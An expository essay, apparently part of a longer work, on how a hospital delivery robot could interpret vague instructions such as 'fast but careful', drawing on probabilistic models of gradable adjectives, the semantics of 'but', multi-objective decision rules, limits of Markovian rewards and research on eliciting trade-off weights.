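Lassiter and Goodman's listener works out the standard afresh in each conversation. Qing and Franke, in *Meaning and Use of Gradable Adjectives*, suppose instead that a community settles on standards that serve it well in the long run, so that speakers already know roughly what "tall" requires before they open their mouths. What makes a standard good is its expected success, the average chance that the listener ends up believing in the true degree. For the robot's trips this is

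ES(θ) = sum of P(t)² over trips that miss the standard + sum of P(t)² / F(θ) over trips that meet it

One P(t) is the chance that the trip occurs, and the other factor, P(t) or P(t) / F(θ), is the probability the listener then gives it. With the original prior and a standard of 80 seconds, the trips that meet the standard contribute (0.01 + 0.04) / 0.3 = 0.167 and the others contribute 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.21, for a total score of 0.377. Standards of 60 and 110 seconds both score 0.35, and 160 scores 0.29. A standard of 240 scores 0.26, the same as if nobody ever used the word. The score clearly favors a middle standard without any adjustment of α.

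For each adjective, Qing and Franke add a term that shifts its standard up or down regardless of the comparison class. People might call a window open, for instance, even if it is the least open one in the building. The higher a standard's total score, the more likely speakers are to adopt it. The probability that they will call a given trip fast is the sum of the probabilities of all the standards the trip meets.

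To test this, Qing and Franke showed 96 people sets of 36 pictures and asked them to tick every item they would call "big", "dark", "tall" or "full". The sets differed in how many items lay at each end of the scale. When more items lay near the top of the scale, people applied the word to a smaller share of the lower ones, as the model predicts. The model's parameters came mostly from an earlier experiment by Solt and Gotzner with 194 people. Its predictions accounted for 96% of the variation in the new answers (R² = 0.96), and 90% excluding the easy cases near 0% and 100%. The fit was worst for "tall" in two of the four kinds of set, possibly because the two experiments drew their figures with different proportions.

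That is impressive for such a simple model, but the participants could see the whole comparison class on the screen. The model also needed a separate adjustment for each of the four words, so a designer could not assume that the adjustment for "tall" works for "fast", even with perfect records of the robot's trip times.

### "Warm" said in winter

Someone in Maryland steps outside in winter and says "It's warm". They could mean warm for winter or warm for the time of year as a whole, and they haven't said which. Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman (2017), in *Warm (for winter)*, extended the Lassiter–Goodman model so that the listener infers the comparison class as well. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, later wrote the listener's task as

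L1(x, class | u, k) ∝ S1(u | x, class) × P(x | k) × P(class | k)

where x is the temperature and k is what the listener knows about the thing described, in this case that it is a winter day. The listener asks how likely a speaker would be to say "warm" under each class, given the temperatures that winter days usually have. Few winter days are warm for the year, so a speaker with the whole year in mind would seldom have occasion to say so. "Warm for winter" is the better guess. "It's cold" is different, since most winter days are cold for the year, and that meaning stays plausible.

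In their 2017 experiment, Tessler and colleagues asked 262 people to choose between two paraphrases, such as "warm relative to other days in winter" and "warm relative to other days of the year". The items covered height, price, temperature, duration and weight. For winter days, people chose the narrower class more often for "warm" than for "cold", and for summer days they chose it more often for "cold". They also preferred the narrower class overall, which the model predicts because a word is more informative when the things being compared vary less. The model accounted for 96.5% of the variation between items, but this doesn't show how well it would predict new answers, because Tessler and colleagues used the same answers, together with those of 95 people in a second experiment, to estimate participants' beliefs about quantities such as winter temperatures.

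Tessler and Goodman then let people answer in their own words. They analysed answers from 750 participants, who completed sentences such as "They're tall relative to other ..." for 540 combinations of adjective and category, including "fast" and "slow". About 60% of the 26,317 usable answers named the narrow category that the question had introduced. As in the first study, participants were more likely to interpret a "fast" elephant as fast for an elephant and a "slow" one as slow for an animal.

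If this carries over to the ward, the nurse's praise and complaints may use different comparison classes. If everyone knows that hospital robots are slower than people, "that was fast" probably means fast for a robot, while "that was slow" is more likely to mean slow compared with a person. A robot that interprets both remarks by the same standard will treat them as inconsistent.

Tessler and Goodman also tested a model of a listener who uses only the literal meaning of the word and doesn't think about the speaker. This listener can't separate their own knowledge that the man is a basketball player from the speaker's possible comparison of him with people in general. The model predicts that "tall" suggests "tall for a basketball player" more strongly than "short" suggests "short for a basketball player", but people's answers showed the opposite pattern.

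Reasoning about what is remarkable enough to mention only partly explains how people choose a comparison class. A version of the model that treated the two classes as equally likely beforehand accounted for 14% of the variation between items. Adding a bias towards everyday categories such as "dogs" over broad ones such as "animals" raised this to about 71%, and adding how often people use each phrase raised it to 77%. A robot would therefore mostly need to know how the staff of this hospital usually group trips, robots and trays. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) treats the unknown comparison class as one case of a listener's uncertainty about the context, so the same method could cover other uncertainties, such as whether the nurse knows that a lift is out of order.

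### What the word conveys and when it is true

The robot has to infer which trip the nurse means by "fast" before it sets off, and predict after it arrives whether the nurse will agree that the trip was fast. Xiang and colleagues tested both models on both kinds of question.

The experiments used 48 sets of five pictures that differed in one respect, such as candles of five heights, and paired each set with two opposite adjectives, for 96 items. To supply the priors, 97 people saw the sets without any adjective and picked the "most likely" picture from each. Another 116 people ticked every picture that a sentence such as "It is tall" appropriately describes, as a proxy for judging whether the sentence was true. A further 135 read that someone had seen a candle and that it was tall, then guessed which of the five it was. The table gives R² for each model's predictions. "Communicated" refers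 to the guesses, and "maximum" and "minimum" refer to adjectives whose standard is the top or bottom of a scale.

| Adjectives | Lassiter and Goodman, communicated | Lassiter and Goodman, truth | Qing and Franke, communicated | Qing and Franke, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Relative ("tall") | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Maximum ("straight") | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
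| Minimum ("bent") | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Across all the items, both models predict what a word communicates better than when people will accept it as true, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the models' poor estimates of the standard. For relative adjectives such as "fast", however, the gap reverses in Lassiter and Goodman's model and nearly vanishes in Qing and Franke's. The problem is with words that have an endpoint. People rarely accepted "straight" for anything but the straightest picture, but Lassiter and Goodman's model treated such words much as if they were relative and predicted that people would accept them for too many pictures. A robot told to be "safe", or a coding agent told to deliver "error-free" work, could use this model to guess what the user expects but should not use it to decide whether the result qualifies.

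Xiang and colleagues also computed the standards that would reproduce people's truth judgments and used them to predict what the words communicate. For relative adjectives, the fit was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for Qing and Franke's own standards. This exploratory analysis suggests that a single set of standards may not work equally well for both of the robot's questions.

None of the 21 adjectives was "fast" or "careful", and five pictures make a coarse scale. The R² of Lassiter and Goodman's model for what is communicated also depended on the settings, ranging from 0.26 to 0.81 across 110 combinations of rationality and cost. The worked example above shows how the inference runs, but its α and ln 2 would need to be fitted to data before being used in a real robot.

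### Whose expectations the robot should use

Both models take P(t) to be common knowledge. In practice, the robot has a log of all its trips, and the nurse has seen only some of them. Suppose the log gives the original prior, with its mean of 122 seconds, but this nurse mostly works during visiting hours and has come to expect 172. Using its own log and an α of 1, the robot infers that the nurse has a trip of about 100 seconds in mind, most likely option C. Using the nurse's expectations, it would infer about 126 seconds, most likely option D. The robot's fuller log therefore leads it to misinterpret the nurse, which doubles the chance of a spill from 1% to 2%.

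Philosophers disagree about whether the speaker's state of mind fixes the standard. Lewis argues in *Metasemantics without semantic intentions* that a salient comparison class and the relevant facts fix it instead. On that view, a nurse with mistaken beliefs about the corridor could be wrong about which trips are fast. Lewis may well be right about what makes it true that a trip is fast, but the robot is trying to bring the tray the way the nurse wants, so it needs to know what the nurse expects, even when those expectations are mistaken.

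Those expectations are hard to measure. When Xiang and colleagues had people rate every picture on a slider instead of picking the most likely one, the resulting priors were almost flat and no longer distinguished one type of adjective from another. Tessler and Goodman avoided asking for quantities, since few people know how many decibels a diesel engine makes. They asked another 375 people questions such as whether a winter day would be cold relative to other days of the year, and inferred from the answers the temperatures people had in mind. A designer could use the same method to infer what trip times nurses expect.

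The standard behind "careful" is even harder to infer. A nurse who has watched 30 trips has more likely than not seen no spills, whether the risk per trip is 1% or 2%. The nurse's sense of what is normal can therefore hardly separate options C and D by their spill rates, and it probably rests on what the nurse can see, such as how sharply the robot turns. A robot that infers a standard for "careful" from a prior over spill rates is using a prior that the nurse doesn't have.

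The robot should therefore keep a distribution over standards. In the example with α at 4, the single best guess is 80 seconds, and a robot that used only that guess would classify a 110-second trip as not fast. Under the full distribution, the trip has a better than 40% chance of counting as fast, which the robot can weigh along with the trip's lower risk of a spill. A distribution is also easy to correct. If the speaker praises a 110-second trip, the robot can rule out the standards of 60 and 80 seconds and rescale the rest to 0.51 for 110 seconds, 0.28 for 160 and 0.21 for 240. If it had stored only the 80-second guess, the praise would show that the guess was wrong but not what should replace it.

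## What "but" adds, and the objectives a two-part request can stand for

The nurse could have asked for a "fast and careful" trip instead of a "fast but careful" one. "But" and "and" have the same truth conditions, so any trip that satisfies one request also satisfies the other. Toosarvandani (2014), in *Contrast and the structure of discourse*, distinguishes three uses of "but" that differ in what else the speaker conveys.

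In one use of "but", the first half of the sentence raises an expectation that the second half denies. The linguist Robin Lakoff's example is "John is tall, but he is no good at basketball", which suggests that tall people are usually good at it. "Fast but careful" fits this pattern, because people expect a robot in a hurry to be careless and the nurse is telling it not to be.

The corrective use needs a negation in the first half, as in "not fast but careful", which asks for care instead of speed. German and Spanish have separate words for it, *sondern* and *sino*. The remaining use, semantic opposition, applies contrasting words to different things, as in "John is tall, but Bill is short" or "Take the drinks fast but the blood samples slowly". The second example sets one requirement for the drinks and another for the samples, so there is nothing to trade off.

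### Whether the second half counts for more

If "but" only denies an expectation, the order of the halves shouldn't affect what the robot has to do. "Careful but fast" denies a different expectation, that a careful robot will be slow, but the user still wants a trip that is both careful and fast.

In 1977 the French linguists Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot proposed a stronger account, in which a speaker who says "p but q" presents p as an argument for some conclusion and q as a stronger argument against it. Suppose an employer is wondering whether to hire John and a colleague says, "He is intelligent, but he doesn't do his work." The colleague is advising against hiring him. If the halves were swapped, the advice would be to hire him. The outweighed half still counts as a reason. In *Slovenian Lectures*, Ducrot discusses "Peter would have liked to come", which implies that Peter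 stayed away but still gives an argument for his coming, namely that he wanted to.

If the robot is choosing between B (80 s, 4%) and C (110 s, 2%), "fast" is an argument for B and "careful" for C. "Fast but careful" should favour C, and "careful but fast" should favour B. Since B and C tie when avoiding a spill is worth 1,500 seconds, the first phrase puts k above 1,500 and the second puts it below. But if the robot were choosing between D and E, the same reasoning would put k above 16,000 for "fast but careful". The account can therefore identify which option to favour in a given choice, but it can't supply k by itself.

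The prediction also depends on which conclusion the nurse is rejecting. Anscombre and Ducrot allow the rejected conclusion to be the opposite of the second half, in this case that the robot needn't be careful. Giving care any weight contradicts that conclusion, so "but" doesn't reduce the weight on speed. Toosarvandani objects that some sentences with "but" have no rejected conclusion, and proposes that "but" relates each half to the question the speakers are trying to answer. Winterstein, in *Linking argumentativity and information structure in adversatives*, argues that a full account needs both argument and contrast.

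*'But' Implicatures* (Janssens and Schaeken, 2016) tested whether people give more weight to the second half of a "but" sentence. In the study, 210 Dutch-speaking students read 16 short stories about someone making a decision. In one, a mother wonders whether to let her daughter have a teddy bear and thinks, "Ella has been bad, but she lost her teddy bear." The students then chose the conclusion she would draw. When the conclusions began with "so", students chose the one supported by the second half in 64% of cases with "but" and in 56% when a full stop replaced it. This suggests that "but" has a small effect beyond the order of the halves.

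The strength of the arguments, which other people had rated beforehand, had a much larger effect. Students followed the second half in 82% of cases when it was the stronger argument and in 35% when it was the weaker, averaged over "but" and the full stop. In an earlier experiment by Janssens and Schaeken, most people who read "Chocolate is very tasty, but I have blond hair" still concluded that the speaker would eat the chocolate.

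This suggests that the contents of the tray should matter more to the robot than the order of the words. A nurse who says "careful but fast" about blood samples probably minds a spill more than one who says "fast but careful" about water. But the students judged yes-or-no decisions in stories, and there appears to be no experiment on whether people balance speed and care differently when they hear the two phrases as instructions.

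Some software has used a cruder rule, classifying a review of the form "A but B" as favourable or unfavourable based on B alone. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, found that imposing this rule on a small neural network raised its accuracy on such sentences from 80.25% to 89.56%. The rule helped most with sentences that human raters found ambiguous, and slightly hurt accuracy on the clearest ones. Ignoring A may do little harm when labelling a review positive or negative, but a robot that ignored "fast" would choose E.

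The nurse might also use a contrast in feedback, as in "Although I wanted it fast, I preferred the second trip", which suggests that the second trip was slower. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference with invented words in *WUGNECTIVES*. For example, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. The 17 open language models they tested did no better than chance with words such as "although" and "but". Models trained for step-by-step reasoning did best overall, but they struggled with contrasts too. All 17 belong to older model families, so current agents may well do better.

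Brubaker and colleagues also point out that the inference is weaker for gradable words. Someone who loves tall buildings can prefer Austin to New York even though Austin has some. Similarly, the nurse's second trip may have been fast, though slower than the first.

### Five rules for choosing a trip

However much weight "but" gives to care, the robot still needs a rule for picking a row of its table, and "fast but careful" is compatible with at least five such rules.

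| Rule | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Meet two standards | at most 120 s and at most 2% | C |
| Meet two standards | at most 90 s and at most 2% | none |
| Fastest within a spill limit | 4% | B |
| Fastest within a spill limit | 2% | C |
| Fastest within a spill limit | 1% | D |
| Most careful within a time limit | 90 s | B |
| Most careful within a time limit | 180 s | D |
| Strict priority | care first | E |
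| Strict priority | speed first | A |
| Weighted sum | k = 600 | B |
| Weighted sum | k = 3,000 | C |
| Weighted sum | k = 18,000 | E |

The rule of *two standards* can leave several trips tied or rule out all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a version that always gives a ranking, by counting how many standards each option meets. With standards of 90 seconds and 2%, all five trips still tie, because A and B meet only the time standard and C, D and E meet only the spill standard.

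Under a *constrained* rule, the agent treats one demand as a limit and pursues the other as far as the limit allows. In Skalse and Abate's version, if no option meets the limit, the agent chooses the one that comes closest. A robot with a spill limit of 0.2% would therefore choose E.

Limits can lead to odd trade-offs. Suppose an engineer improves B so that it still takes 80 seconds but spills only 2.1% of the time. With a limit of 2%, the robot still chooses C, taking 30 more seconds to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 30,000 seconds per spill avoided. Yet it doesn't choose D over C, which would take only 5,000 more seconds per spill avoided. No value of k justifies both choices. The limit makes more sense if it comes from outside, for instance from a hospital rule that no trip may carry a risk above 2%.

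A constrained rule can also reverse the effect of word order. Suppose "fast" means at most 120 seconds and "careful" means at most 4%, so that both B and C qualify. If the second half of the phrase sets the limit, "fast but careful" means the fastest trip that is careful enough, which is B, and "careful but fast" means the most careful trip that is fast enough, which is C. Anscombre and Ducrot's account also gives the second half a kind of precedence, but as a heavier weight rather than a limit, so it leads to C for the first phrase and B for the second. An experiment that asked people to choose between B and C after hearing each phrase could show which interpretation they use.

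Under *strict priority*, which Skalse and Abate call lexicographic, the second objective matters only when options tie exactly on the first. Exact ties are rare with measured quantities, so a robot that put care first would almost never consider speed. It would take an hour on a trip to cut the spill risk from 0.5% to 0.49%. A nurse who wanted that would have no reason to say "fast". A softer version counts small differences as ties. If differences of up to half a percentage point don't matter, D ties with E on care and wins on speed.

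The *weighted sum*, the cost formula introduced at the start, uses the same exchange rate throughout, so a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on the other. At k = 3,000, the robot would accept a 50% chance of a spill to save 25 minutes. That may be sensible for water, but many people would refuse it for irreplaceable blood samples.

### Wordings that suggest a rule

People often add words that favour one of these rules. The matches below are informal judgements about English, and none comes from an experiment.

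"As fast as is safe" makes speed the goal and safety the limit. "Be as careful as you can, but be back in three minutes" makes care the goal and time the limit, so the robot should choose D if the three minutes cover only the trip in the table. "Above all, don't spill it" sounds like strict priority, but a nurse who says it would probably object to the hour-long trip, so a tight limit or a large k is probably closer to what they mean. "Quickly, without cutting corners" also sets a limit, but perhaps on the robot's procedure. The robot can't skip the label check, but the request may not settle which of A to E it should choose. "It's worth waiting a bit to avoid a spill" suggests a weighted sum, although the robot still has to work out how long "a bit" is.

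There is better evidence that software has trouble telling goals from limits. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes a system built at the telecoms company Ericsson that turns operators' requests about mobile networks into structured templates with separate fields for objectives and constraints. Before any extra training, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, got the objectives right in 45% of cases, the constraints in 21.5% and the whole template in 11.3%. After training on the task, the figures rose to 100%, 98% and 98%.

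The untrained model's templates were always correctly formatted, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted them all. Some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar network terms, and a larger model might have made fewer. Even so, a robot that fills in "careful" as an objective when the nurse meant a limit would still produce a correctly formatted template.

Demirel and colleagues also use a second language model, which monitors the results and proposes a different trade-off when the constraints are too strict for the network to meet. The nurse who asks for 90 seconds and 2% needs a system that can do the same.

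### A trip that no weighted sum selects

Suppose an engineer adds a new route, F, which takes 100 seconds and has a 3% chance of a spill. It is slower and safer than B, and faster and riskier than C, so none of the other options dominates it and it belongs on the Pareto frontier. The costs are

B: 80 + 0.04k

F: 100 + 0.03k

C: 110 + 0.02k

F beats B only if k is above 2,000 and beats C only if k is below 1,000, so F cannot beat both at any value of k. It comes closest at k = 1,500, where B and C each have a loss of 140 and F has a loss of 145.

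On a graph of spill chance against time, a straight line from B to C passes through 2.67% at 100 seconds, and F lies above it at 3%. A weighted sum can select only options on the lower edge of the graph, meaning those with no line between two other options passing beneath them. As k rises, the robot's choice therefore switches from B to C without ever being F.

Other rules do select F, such as choosing the fastest option with a spill chance of at most 3%, or the most careful option that takes at most 105 seconds. A *non-linear* score can also select it. For example, the robot could divide each time by 100 seconds and each spill chance by 3%, then score the trip by the larger result. F has the lowest score at 1, compared with 1.1 for C and 1.33 for B. The designer still has to choose the 100 seconds and the 3%, which serve much the same purpose as k.

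Skipping F, as a weighted sum does, is no loss if the nurse cares about averages over many trips. A robot that alternates between B and C averages 95 seconds and a 3% chance of a spill, which is faster than F and just as safe. But alternating fails if a patient needs each tray within 105 seconds, because every trip by C would be late. The choice between a weighted sum and a limit therefore depends partly on whether the request concerns the robot's average performance or each trip.

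### What a single reward can express

In reinforcement learning, the reward an agent receives at each step is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Skalse and Abate asked which combinations of objectives a single Markovian reward can express. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all of the agent's possible *policies*, or ways of behaving, in the right order.

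They proved that a single Markovian reward can express a combination of objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives can. A single Markovian reward therefore can't express strict priority, counting standards met, or maximising one objective within a limit, except in special cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit.

The tray example shows why. Suppose the robot should be as fast as possible while spilling at most 2% of trays on average. It could choose routes at random, taking B on 40% of trips and E on 60%, for an average of 176 seconds and a 1.9% chance of a spill. This mixture is better than B alone, which breaks the limit, and better than E alone, which takes 240 seconds. But under a single reward, the mixture's score is the average of the scores for B and E, so it can't be higher than both.

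The result depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward always exists if it only has to make one fixed way of behaving the best. A designer who wants F can reward the robot for taking F, but has to know in advance that F is the answer. In complicated settings, the agent may also never find the best policy, so the reward needs to rank the imperfect policies it does find. This is why Skalse and Abate require a full ordering. Strict priority shows the difference between the two requirements. Among A to E, any k above 16,000 leads to E being chosen, as does putting care first. If the hour-long trip with a 0.49% risk became available, k would have to be above 33.6 million for that trip to be chosen.

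"Careful" can also mean avoiding gambles, as when someone prefers a certain payoff of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by making each extra unit of payoff count for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that, under ordinary conditions, no Markovian reward can reproduce this adjustment across all possible courses of events.

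"Careful" can also mean staying able to undo things, as in "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Whether a robot meets this requirement depends on what it could do as well as what it does. For one known corridor, a designer can list the places the robot can't get back from and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong in a different building.

Agents may still be able to learn such tasks. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priority and for goals with limits, and sketch a method for any objective that varies smoothly with the separate scores. They also cite Shuwa Miura, who showed in 2022 that limits on several rewards can specify sets of acceptable policies that no single reward can.

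A designer can sometimes get around the restriction by giving the agent more information about its situation. If the robot has access to a clock, an ordinary reward can penalise it for passing 105 seconds, which handles a deadline on each trip. The clock doesn't help with a limit on the average number of spills, which requires a method that tracks spills separately from time.

All five rules also assume that the nurse could rank any two trips if asked. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, doubt this when objectives conflict, as speed and safety can in driving. Their method lets people say that they prefer the first option, prefer the second, find the two equally good or can't compare them. Many existing methods discard "can't compare" answers. Drago and colleagues treat these answers as a sign that the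 objectives conflict, and use them to learn a separate score for each objective.

On this approach, if a nurse can't choose between B and C, the robot could learn that both time and spills matter and discard any trip that is worse than another on both. It would still have to choose between B and C on the next trip.

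## From "important" to an exchange rate

The nurse could add that care is more important than speed, but the robot would still have to turn this into a value of k, the number of seconds worth spending to avoid one spill. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes 12 mistakes that people often make when stating such an exchange rate. Other researchers have studied the error of rating an objective's importance without considering how much of it is at stake.

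### What a weight multiplies

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several objectives, usually add up a score for each objective. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, write this *additive value model* as

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + ... + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is how well an option does on objective i, vᵢ converts that into a score, and wᵢ is the weight. The weights add up to 1. Analysts often give the worst available outcome a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. If the scores rise in a straight line between those ends, the tray robot has

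speed score = (240 − seconds) / 180

care score = (8 − percentage chance of a spill) / 7.5

| Option | Speed score | Care score | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (60 s, 8%) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B (80 s, 4%) | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| C (110 s, 2%) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| D (160 s, 1%) | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| E (240 s, 0.5%) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With equal weights the robot chooses C. Going from the bottom of the speed scale to the top saves 180 seconds, and going from the bottom of the care scale to the top avoids 0.075 spills per trip. Equal weights make these two improvements worth the same, so one whole spill is worth 180 / 0.075 = 2,400 seconds. For any weights,

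k = (weight on care / weight on speed) × (range of times / range of spill chances)

The nurse supplies the first factor, but the second comes from the list of routes. A weight in this model is therefore a *scaling constant*, the value of a full step on one scale relative to a full step on another. It has no meaning until somebody specifies how long the steps are.

If "more important" means a larger weight, "care is more important than speed" puts k above 2,400 when the robot can choose from all five routes. It would put k above 1,500 if only B and C were open, and above 16,000 if only D and E were open.

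### A route that nobody wants

Suppose the ten-minute detour through the basement has a 0.4% chance of a spill. It takes six minutes longer than E and lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so it is the best route only for someone who would spend more than 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, to avoid one spill.

Adding this route to the list increases the range of times from 180 to 540 seconds, but the range of spill chances only from 7.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Equal weights now imply that k is 540 / 0.076, or about 7,100. As a result, the robot switches from C to D and every trip takes 50 seconds longer, although the robot will never use the added route.

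To keep k at 2,400, the weight on speed has to rise from 0.5 to 0.75. When the range of an objective triples, its weight must triple relative to the others before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Decision analysts call this requirement *range sensitivity*. A program that rescales its objectives whenever its list of options changes, but keeps the user's weights, changes the exchange rate without warning. The designer can prevent this by storing k, or by storing each weight with the range it was set for.

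### Direct ratings, swings and trade-offs

The simplest way to get a weight is to ask for it. In SMART, a rating technique that the psychologist Ward Edwards described in the 1970s, people rank the objectives by importance and then give them points in proportion. If the nurse gives care 100 points and speed 50, k is 2 × 2,400 = 4,800 and the robot chooses C. If the basement route is added to the list, the same points make k about 14,200 and the robot chooses D. Parnell and Trainor quote a 1994 paper in which Edwards and Hutton Barron reject SMART as "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored the ranges.

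In *swing weighting*, the nurse rates improvements instead of objectives. The nurse imagines the worst possible trip, which takes 240 seconds and has an 8% chance of a spill, and decides whether to first cut the time to 60 seconds or the risk to 0.5%. Suppose the nurse picks the risk. That improvement gets 100 points, and the nurse rates the improvement in time relative to it, say at 80. The weights for risk and time are then in the ratio 100 to 80, so k is 1.25 × 2,400 = 3,000 and the robot chooses C.

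With the basement route on the list, the imagined trip takes 600 seconds. Lowering its risk from 8% to 0.4% is worth 228 seconds to a nurse whose k is 3,000, while shortening it to a minute saves 540 seconds. The nurse should now improve the time first and give the risk only 42 points out of 100, which again makes k about 3,000. The order in which the nurse ranks care and speed therefore differs between the two lists, even though the nurse's preferences are the same.

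*Trade-off questions* ask the nurse to make two options equally good. The robot describes option A, which takes 60 seconds with an 8% risk, and asks how long a trip with a 4% risk could take before the nurse would rather have A. If the answer is 180 seconds, the nurse would accept 120 extra seconds to lower the risk by 0.04, so k is 3,000. This method gives k without any weights, and the answer shouldn't depend on which other routes exist. But the questions are hard to answer, because the nurse has to imagine a trip that isn't on offer and judge small probabilities.

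Swing weighting isn't easy either. Parnell and Trainor, who taught it to engineering students, found that students say they understand it but go back to rating importance as soon as they meet a measure that feels familiar. Their remedy is a grid with importance along the top and variation down the side, which makes people consider both before they weight an objective. The US Army used the grid in a study of which bases to close. In the robot's case, "avoiding spills" would always sit in the high-importance column, but it would drop to the low-variation row if every route had a spill risk of about 1%.

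### How far people adjust their weights

*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) tested whether people adjust their direct ratings of importance when an attribute's range changes. In the study, 24 psychology students used SMART to evaluate five apartments and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students then did both problems again with a wider or narrower range on one attribute, such as the number of break-ins a year. Their instructions were to take ranges into account. The 20 students who followed the procedure gave 40 revised weights. Nineteen of these moved in the right direction, about what guessing would produce, and one was exactly right.

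The required changes were small, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some real adjustment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore made the next problem as simple as they could. Three cars differed only in fuel economy and weight, and students were told that the experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important. Then every car's miles per gallon doubled. The ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1, but 24 of 34 students said it should stay the same, and only five gave the correct weights. Another 35 students were told that the ratio should change, and only seven moved it in the right direction, though the wording of their instructions may have confused them.

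Later experiments compared methods of eliciting weights. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people's weights adjusted too little to the attribute's range, both when they stated ratios directly and when the weights were estimated statistically by regression, though regression came closer. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reported two experiments on direct ratings, swing weights and trade-off questions. Direct ratings did not respond to the range. The other two methods did, though less than theory requires.

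Von Nitzsch and Weber devised an index for comparing such results. It is 0 if people leave a weight alone and 1 if they change it by exactly the right amount:

index = (new odds − old odds) / (required odds − old odds), where odds = weight / (1 − weight)

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the published values of the index. Von Nitzsch and Weber's values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler, the mean was the same and the values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73. In Fischer's experiments, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

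The table below applies these figures to the robot. The nurse starts with equal weights for A to E, which give a k of 2,400, and then revises them after the basement route is added to the list.

| Index | Typical of | New weight on speed | Implied k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no adjustment | 0.50 | 7,100 | D |
| 0.12 | direct ratings | 0.55 | 5,750 | D |
| 0.34 | the mean of two studies | 0.62 | 4,260 | C |
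| 0.62 | swing weights | 0.69 | 3,210 | C |
| 0.78 | trade-off questions, at best | 0.72 | 2,810 | C |
| 1 | theory | 0.75 | 2,400 | C |

Each route is best over a wide range of k, so any index above about 0.21 keeps the robot on C. Wrong weights can matter just as little in real decisions. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights changed which option came out best in only 3 of 40 cases.

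Monat gives an example where much more adjustment is needed. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style, and is choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins because of a $200 difference, although the most expensive is better in every other respect. Even with an index of 0.62, the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94. The problem is worst when people care a lot about an objective on which the options hardly differ. A robot would face it when choosing among routes with risks of 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.7% for a nurse who has said that care comes first.

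The experiments do not all agree. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* compared five ways of measuring importance, including people's own ratings, and found that the range affected all of them. The trade-off method also has its own bias. In Fischer's experiments, it gave the most important attribute more weight than the other methods did. If the nurse puts care first, trade-off questions may therefore produce a higher k than swing weighting would, and we have no independent measurement of the nurse's k to show which result is more accurate.

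The nurse's k may also change with the options presented. *Range dependent attribute weighting consumer choice* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products. People bought more when higher prices widened the range on offer, and the average participant would pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option widened it. Time could have a similar effect. After seeing a ten-minute route, the nurse may feel that the 50 seconds between C and D hardly matter. A robot that mentions the basement while asking about C and D could therefore raise the k it is trying to measure.

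### The ranges people already have in mind

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt doubted that their students were simply bad at arithmetic. People can usually say which attributes matter most before they see any options, which suggests that they already have a plausible set of options in mind. If so, they would have no reason to change their answer when an experimenter alters the list of options, unless the change was drastic enough to alter what they consider plausible.

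On this explanation, a nurse who says that care is more important than speed is thinking of ordinary trips down the corridor and is right to ignore the basement. The robot is wrong to apply the nurse's weights to a range that the nurse never considered. It makes the same mistake when it takes the comparison class for "fast" from its own list.

Monat describes six studies by Beattie and Baron that fit this account. In five of them, people's weights did not respond to the range. In the sixth, the weights responded strongly. The attributes in that study were scores on made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, so nobody could have prior expectations about them. People seem to use the range they are shown when they don't already have one in mind.

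People may also have a moral reason for leaving weights unchanged. Analysts sometimes say that safety becomes unimportant in choosing between bridge designs when they all far exceed the safety standard. Monat replies that safety is still vital to the people deciding, and only the small differences in safety are unimportant. Someone asked to give safety a weight near zero may refuse because doing so seems to imply that they don't care whether the bridge collapses.

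Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt proposed two remedies. Analysts could drop the word "importance" and ask only about improvements or ties between options, as swing weighting and trade-off questions do. Or they could let people judge importance in their own way and set the scales to match, so that 0 and 1 stand for the ends of a plausible range rather than the worst and best options available.

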